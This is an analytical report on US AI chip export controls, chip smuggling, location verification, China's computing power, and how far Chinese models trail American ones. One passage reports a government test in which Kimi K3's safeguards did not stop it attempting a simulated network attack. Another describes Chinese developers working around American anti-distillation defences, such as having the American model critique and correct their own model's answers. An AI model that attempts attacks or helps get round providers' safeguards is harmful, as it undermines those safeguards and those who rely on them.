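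**Singapore** relies on its fraud law, which carries up to 20 years in prison. It first used the law in a case over Nvidia servers in February 2025 and charged more people in 2026. But its customs officers can't inspect goods that never enter the country. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the chips Megaspeed bought "did not even enter Singapore", The Korea Times reported.

**Malaysia** has required a permit since July 2025 to export American AI chips or move them through the country, and companies must notify the authorities at least 30 days ahead. Sending the chips on without a permit is now an offence under Malaysian law, so local officials can act against smugglers without having to enforce an American rule.

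**Taiwan** has its own permit system for strategic goods, and in June 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC to the list of customers that exporters need a permit to supply. In the B300 case of August 2026, its prosecutors used export law, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, a quarter of the American maximum. Taiwan's role matters more than Singapore's or Malaysia's in one respect. Its factories make the chips and many of the servers, so investigators can reach the staff who release the goods.

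BIS is trying to make this help less voluntary, partly by considering it in licence decisions under the November 2026 rule. Its annual report says that new trade agreements commit several countries to align with American controls and coordinate on enforcement.

### Nvidia's denials and the Senate hearing

Huang said on a visit to Taiwan in 2025 that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," as quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Singapore had already charged three men by then. In October 2026 Nvidia admitted some diversion but called it insignificant compared with the computing power China already had, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The amount is hard to call insignificant if Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is even roughly right.

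Enforcement depends partly on chipmakers checking where their products end up. In 2025, the New York Times reported that the US Commerce Department was investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data center company that had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips, was helping Chinese companies get around the export controls. Nvidia said that it had visited Megaspeed's sites and found no evidence that chips had been diverted.

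On 3 December he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," according to The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken the export rules. In his opening statement, he said he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics".

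*NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* (Dent, 2026) reported in October that US officials had pointed to gaps in Nvidia's due diligence, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has questioned its culture of compliance. After Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified behind closed doors on 2 December, Brian Mast said the company seemed to have had "controls like a video game chip making company", according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Lawmakers also said Teter had contradicted Huang.

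The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department's Megaspeed investigation moved to the Justice Department after a senior Nvidia executive contacted Commerce officials. Nobody has published evidence that this contact caused the transfer. At the hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Commerce had "reportedly muzzled investigators" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Warren is right, more agents would not have solved the problem.

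### Nvidia's tracking requirement

Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its software for monitoring chips in data centres. The software can report which chips a customer has and where they are, for the Commerce Department to audit. Nvidia also promised more visits to customers after delivery and created a chief compliance officer post, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

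Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time. Even if all were B200s, they would provide only about 1% of the computing power Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026. The requirement should raise the number of chips covered considerably, but a smuggler's front company may claim to be some other kind of customer.

### How to locate a chip

Location software can rely on what the customer's network reports, which a dishonest customer could falsify. A stronger method measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer describes the basic arrangement, which uses trusted "landmark" servers at known locations:

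1. A landmark server sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back.
3. The server checks the signature against the chip's public key, which confirms that this particular chip replied.
4. The server notes how long the exchange took.

Nothing travels faster than light, and light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The message has to go both ways, so the chip can be no farther away than this:

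maximum distance = round-trip time ÷ 2 × 200 km per millisecond

A round trip of 10 milliseconds over fibre puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip is supposed to be across the border in Johor. Hong Kong is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer. An answer in 10 milliseconds rules out Hong Kong and all of mainland China.

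A smuggler might use a radio link for the whole distance, and radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 kilometres per millisecond. A cautious inspector would therefore set the limit for a 10-millisecond reply at 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Hong Kong.

A smuggler cannot make a chip's answer arrive sooner. Delaying it only makes the chip look farther away than it is, and therefore more suspicious. Relaying the message through a computer in Johor to a chip in Shenzhen does not help, because the message still has to travel to Shenzhen and back.

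A chip that hasn't been smuggled can also appear too far away, because cables rarely run straight, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. A slow reply is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove smuggling. Using several landmarks narrows the area, since the chip has to be within range of all of them, but the method can still only identify a region. It works badly near borders. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a chip would have to reply to a server there in well under 2 milliseconds to confirm that it was still in Vietnam.

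The method depends on the key staying secret. If someone extracted it from a chip, a cheap device in Johor could sign messages while the chip ran in Shenzhen. Disconnecting a chip also defeats the method, although if a few thousand chips stopped responding soon after delivery, BIS would know where to send its officers. At present BIS has to choose its roughly 1,800 checks a year with much less information.

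Signed replies would have exposed the dummy servers in the Supermicro case, since a dummy has no key to sign with. But they would not have detected most rentals, because a chip in Malaysia sends the same reply whether its user is a Malaysian bank or ByteDance.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced by members of both parties in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require some way of tracking advanced AI chips sent abroad. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan called for the government to explore location verification. According to Infobae, the bill would accept site inspections or sworn statements from companies as alternatives to timed signals from the chip. Inspections and statements are much easier to cheat, so the requirement's effectiveness would depend largely on which methods BIS accepts. CSET concluded in September 2026 that signals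 from the chip were also the cheapest option.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, saying its requirements were untested and might not be feasible. Nvidia has also argued that governments should not force chipmakers to build in back doors or remote "kill switches", because hackers could exploit them and foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. That is a reasonable objection to a kill switch but a weaker one to the bill, which would let officials locate a chip but not disable it. Still, Nvidia had some reason to fear that any tracking would reduce its sales, because Chinese officials had already cited security concerns when they told companies to avoid the H20.

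The feasibility objection now looks weak. Researchers have demonstrated the timing method on H100s, and Nvidia is making its own tracking software compulsory for some customers. Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could meet its requirements. Nvidia has not commented on his account. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

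The Chip Security Act and the AI OVERWATCH Act were both in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had led a successful effort to remove a different chip measure from the defence bill. This time Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Chip Security Act in the final text, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 5 December both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

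## What the controls have done to China's computing power and AI models

Counting smuggled chips is not enough to tell whether the controls have worked. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are about AI rather than semiconductors. On that view, they succeed if China has much less computing power than the United States and weaker models as a result. The controls could achieve both and still be a mistake if they turned Huawei into a serious rival to Nvidia. They should also be judged against a world without controls, not against a China that has no chips.

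### How much computing power China has

At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and China's share had fallen over time. The figure covers legally imported chips and Huawei's chips, but not smuggled ones.

Google had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, which implies that the world had about 20 million. On that basis, China's legal imports and Huawei chips came to about 1.1 million. Adding the middle estimate for smuggled chips, 660,000, brings China to almost 1.8 million, or roughly 8% of the world's computing power.

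Legal imports are harder to separate from Chinese-made chips. Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's largest source of computing power, at least on paper, so Huawei probably supplied at least half of the 1.1 million. The H20s and the 100,000 A800s ordered for 2023 account for about 250,000, which leaves at most 850,000 for Huawei.

| Source | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share of China's total |
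|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 250,000 to 550,000 | 14% to 31% |
| Huawei's chips | 550,000 to 850,000 | 31% to 48% |
| Smuggled chips | About 660,000 | 38% |
| Total | About 1.76 million | 100% |

This total is somewhat low because it leaves out China's smaller chipmakers and the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. One of those chipmakers, Cambricon, shipped an estimated 142,000 accelerators in 2025 (Cunningham 2026, *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*). The three rental deals with reported chip numbers would add about 120,000 H100-equivalents, but nobody has counted the rest.

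Google alone owned nearly three times as much computing power as all of China, even counting China's smuggled chips. Google also runs its search engine on these chips and rents many of them to customers such as Anthropic, so not all of that computing power goes into its own AI models. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's total computing power of this kind, up from 63% in early 2024.

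In October 2026 Epoch AI published a separate estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power produced since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there. This method measures where chips are rather than who owns them. It probably includes some smuggled chips, because importers can declare them openly in China.

China's share has probably shrunk during 2026. If the world's stock has tripled since the end of 2025, China would have needed about 3 million more H100-equivalents by November to keep its 8%. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 880,000 in the whole year, and only tens of thousands of licensed H200s have reached Chinese users. Smuggling would have had to grow several times over to make up the difference.

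The gap in computing power between the largest sites is even wider. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, about as much computing power as all the chips that Chinese companies had legally bought or got from Huawei by the end of 2025.

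### How far Chinese models trail

The gap in models is much smaller. Since 2023, every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's capabilities index has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found a similar gap when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. It treated models as students and test questions as exam questions of varying difficulty. Each model gets an ability score θ and each question a difficulty score δ, and the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between them:

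chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI then found the scores that best fitted the results and rescaled them so that every 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12 times better. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

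The size of the gap depended heavily on the test:

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME 2025) | 97% | 100% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 96% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 81% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 79% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 78% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 71% |

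On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the model seemed only about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained for. The Decoder still suspected a political agenda in *China is falling behind in the AI race*. It pointed out that an independent index from the company Artificial Analysis showed a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's results showed a growing one.

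In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The model beat the best American ones at designing the visible parts of websites and apps. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes a report entitled "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

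Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking. British and American government testers gave it a simulated company network to attack in 32 steps, and it reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It also never took full control of a target program in 41 attempts, while the best American models did so about 20 times (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But it did complete the network attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. BIS had named powerful cyberattacks as one reason for the controls. By this evidence, the controls may have delayed that capability in China but have not prevented it.

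Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm, reported in October that the best Chinese model trailed US rivals by 3% on a benchmark called LiveBench, down from 9% in May. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. Stanford University's annual AI report, summarised by Caixin Global (2026), had put the gap between US and Chinese models at 2.7% in April.

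These percentages are a poor guide to how far China is behind. When models get close to a test's maximum score, the test can no longer show how much they differ at harder work. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 3 points behind GPT-5.5 in mathematics and 39 points behind in hacking. Developers also prepare for well-known tests. Many buy training data for the benchmarks they are behind on, according to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, which calls this standard practice at American companies too.

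By late November the gap had probably widened. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt the Chinese models. Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI finding that GLM-5.3, from Beijing's Z.AI, was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic has since surpassed. Six to nine months is therefore a reasonable estimate of the general gap, with a larger one in hacking.

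### Why so few chips go so far

China can train a leading model with 8% of the world's computing power because a single training run uses only a tiny part of that power. Cunningham estimates that Kimi K3's main training run took about 2.4 × 10^25 operations, assuming that Moonshot used about as much text as another Chinese developer disclosed using. An H100 running at 40% of its peak performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so about 7,700 of them, equal to less than half a percent of China's chips, could finish the run in 90 days.

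Developers also need chips for experiments and later stages of training. Cunningham thinks the main run may account for a fifth or less of the computing power a new model needs. Even so, the equivalent of 40,000 H100s for three months would be about 2% of China's stock. The national shortage has less effect on the best model than on how many companies can try to build one, how many ideas they can test and how many customers they can serve.

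Customers have noticed China's shortage of AI chips. After Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, it acknowledged users' complaints that the model was "SLOOOOOOOOOOOOW", according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. The article also suggests that the shortage is one reason Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to download. If Moonshot lacks the chips to serve a customer, an American hosting company can run the model instead.

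Chinese developers have also reduced the work that training takes. LongCat 2.0, a model from the food-delivery company Meituan, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only about 48 billion of them for each token. A common approximation is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. With 35 trillion tokens of training text, that gives:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 operations

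If the model used all its parameters every time, training would take 33 times as many operations. American companies can use the same technique, so it narrows the gap only to the extent that Chinese companies use it more or better.

A company that is behind also needs less computing power for training, because it can read published research and see which ideas worked. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, as CSIS estimates, a company eight months behind needs about half as much as the leader did. This does not explain the whole pattern, because a company with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have to wait about two years to match its results if better methods were its only help.

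Some of the remaining help came from chips outside China. Moonshot rents the computing power it uses to train its models and prefers foreign providers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The company therefore had access to more and better chips than China's domestic total suggests.

### Training on American models' answers

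Chinese developers have also distilled American models, which means sending a stronger model many questions and training their own model on the answers. The chip controls don't stop this because the developer needs only accounts with the American company. Distillation saves computing power because the stronger model's owner has already done the lengthy computation needed to find good answers.

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported. Anthropic said the same month that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by companies including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. Moonshot had said in July that Kimi K3's improvements came from changes to the model's design.

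An unnamed US official told Reuters in November that the US government sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one factor among several.

The number of exchanges fits the second view better. If each one produced 2,000 tokens, 200 million exchanges would produce 400 billion tokens, about 1% of the text that Meituan used to train LongCat, so the answers could not replace ordinary training text. They are most useful late in training, when a relatively small number of good examples can teach a model to reason or write software.

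DeepSeek's own staff estimate that the company is three to six months behind the best American models and would fall nine months behind if it could no longer use distillation, according to SBS News' *미국 칩 규제 강화, 중국 AI모델 개발에 직격탄*, which relays reporting by The Information. By that estimate, distillation saves the company three to six months. That is a lot in this industry, but a nine-month gap would still be small for companies with so few chips.

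American companies have made distillation harder since September. Chinese developers say that US models give shallower answers to suspicious questions, or that the companies pass those questions to a weaker model. One researcher suspects that some companies also make their models use slightly unusual words so that they can recognise the text later. Chinese companies have dedicated teams looking for ways around these defences. In one method, they have the American model repeatedly criticise and correct the Chinese model's answers. Moonshot has also turned to models from Google and Meta, a person familiar with its work told Reuters.

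### What Chinese developers say about shortages

The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres led Chinese companies to estimate how much they depended on rented chips. Moonshot usually goes six months between major releases. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that it expects to need a year or longer if it loses all its foreign computing power, and that capacity in China could not make up the shortfall. Moonshot's next flagship model, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027.

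Z.AI had hoped to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. Defences against distillation had already delayed the model, and the new rule could push its release to the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot has abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and is looking for computing power in Europe.

These accounts come from unnamed people. Companies that want Washington to relax the rules have a reason to exaggerate the damage, but they also have reasons to play it down because they are competing for investors and customers. One researcher at a large Chinese technology company told The Information, "We're finished," and said many colleagues wanted to leave AI training.

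The executives who spoke on the record talked about replacing the American chips. On 19 November, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told investors that domestic chips would support all of its training. The next day Yan Junjie, who runs the AI developer MiniMax, told staff that the company would speed up its switch to chips from Huawei and Alibaba, according to an employee.

### How many chips China makes

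Chinese companies supplied 1.65 million (41%) of the about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025, while Nvidia supplied 2.2 million (55%) and AMD 160,000. Reuters reported these figures, from the market research firm IDC, in Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market*. Nvidia says it had 95% of the market before the controls, according to Tom's Hardware.

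Counting cards overstates Nvidia's strength in China that year, because it could not legally sell its best chips there. If its 2.2 million cards were as fast as the H20 on average, they supplied about 330,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei shipped about 812,000 chips, which would supply over 600,000 H100-equivalents if all were 910Cs. Some were weaker, but Huawei was probably already ahead in total arithmetic speed. The figures also appear to leave out smuggled chips, nearly all of which were Nvidia's.

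In April 2026 DigiTimes forecast that Chinese companies would ship 2.1 million high-end accelerators that year, more than double the number in 2025, and that Huawei would supply over half of China's market. It expected Chinese companies to have about 13% of the world market. Their share of computing power is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips this year and Nvidia 5.9 million, but that Huawei's chips will supply less than 4% as much computing power.

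Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's production. The company's 2026 output depends on four sources, by Epoch AI's estimate:

| Chip | Number in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory without HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled in 2024 or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

About a third of the chips need foreign memory, and the stockpile of it should run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, it would produce only about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia through 2028. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly, but so are the foreign companies that supply Nvidia.

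A lack of advanced manufacturing equipment limits the speed of Huawei's chips. SMIC doesn't have the most advanced lithography machines, and its best process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Huawei's 950DT performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

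Huawei partly makes up for this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 of them with fast links, while Nvidia's comparable system has 72. Huawei's chips are better at running models than at training them, because they trail Nvidia's by less in memory than in arithmetic. According to a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in July 2026 that the company had been allocated 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series. Cunningham considers this ratio of four to one reasonable for running models but puts it at eight or ten to one for training.

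Training on Huawei's chips has been difficult. In August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, even with help from Huawei's engineers, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reported. Less than a year later, Meituan announced that it had trained its LongCat model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Cunningham found the claim technically plausible and estimated that the run took about 33 days. But LongCat performs well below the best models, and DeepSeek and Moonshot still seem to save their Nvidia chips for their most important training runs.

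### The argument over whether the controls work

Chris McGuire, the former US official and a leading defender of the controls, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that the controls should stay. The evidence on computing power supports him. China's share is small and probably shrinking, its chipmakers cannot fill the gap, and its developers say they need foreign chips. The performance of Chinese models is weaker support for his case. If the United States has about nine times as much computing power but its models are only six to nine months ahead, most of its advantage in chips has not turned into an advantage in models.

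That advantage could become more valuable because companies now use AI models to do some of their research. More chips let a company run more of these models at once, which would speed up work on its next model. The gap seems to have widened in the autumn of 2026, which fits this argument, but the measures have not been consistent for long enough to confirm it.

Jensen Huang objects that the controls create competitors for Nvidia. He has said that China is "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, a claim McGuire disputes in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Epoch AI's comparison of the chips suggests that three or four years is more accurate. But Huang is right that Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Chinese executives in a Bloomberg survey expected to spend 46% of their accelerator budgets on domestic chips over the next year, up from 30%, according to TrendForce's *Chinese Firms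 Reportedly Raise Domestic AI Chip Budget Share*. More customers also mean more programmers finding and fixing faults in Huawei's software, one of the company's main weaknesses.

Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity, largely because of the American controls, so more orders cannot raise its output for now. Over a longer period, demand pays for new factories. The memory maker CXMT's share price rose nearly 500% on its first day of trading in 2026, and ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with the company. Even so, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 in an optimistic scenario where China's capacity for making HBM grows eighteenfold by the end of that year, compared with the nearly 100 million that Nvidia should make in 2028.

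Huang's argument also holds only if Beijing cooperates, and it did not for either the H20 or the H200. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies working to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS. American policy has strengthened that effort but is no longer the only reason for it.

Weak enforcement has reduced the American lead in computing power but has not come close to erasing it. By Epoch AI's middle estimate, smuggled chips added about 60% to the computing power China had from legal imports and Huawei. At the top of its range, 1.6 million H100-equivalents, they would supply most of China's computing power. Critics of enforcement argue that a rule evaded so often cannot be working, but even at the top estimate China would have had only about an eighth of the world's total. Weak enforcement has done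 more damage to the controls' military aim, because a weapons laboratory needs so few chips.

### China without the controls

Nobody can know how many chips China would have bought without the controls, but in 2023 about a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue came from the countries under export controls, mainly China. If Chinese companies had bought a fifth of Nvidia's output in 2026, they would have received about 4.6 million H100-equivalents, more than five times Huawei's production. Demand on that scale is plausible, because suppliers asked BIS for permission to sell 3.4 million chips to China in the six months to May 2026.

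A lack of money might have limited these purchases. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent can pay for chips with profits from their other businesses, but smaller developers such as Moonshot depend on investors.

It is even harder to say what Chinese developers would have done with the chips. They might have matched the best American models, or might have put less effort into the efficient designs they are known for. They would almost certainly have served more customers at home and abroad. Huawei would probably have sold fewer AI chips. It would still have had to develop Chinese suppliers, because the United States had cut it off from TSMC in 2020, two years before the general controls on AI chips.

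The November 2026 rule may provide a partial test. Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026, so on its usual schedule the next would come around January 2027. If Kimi K4 arrives six months late, the loss of rented chips will be an obvious possible cause. But American companies began to block distillation more aggressively only two months before the rule took effect, so it will be difficult to tell which caused the delay.
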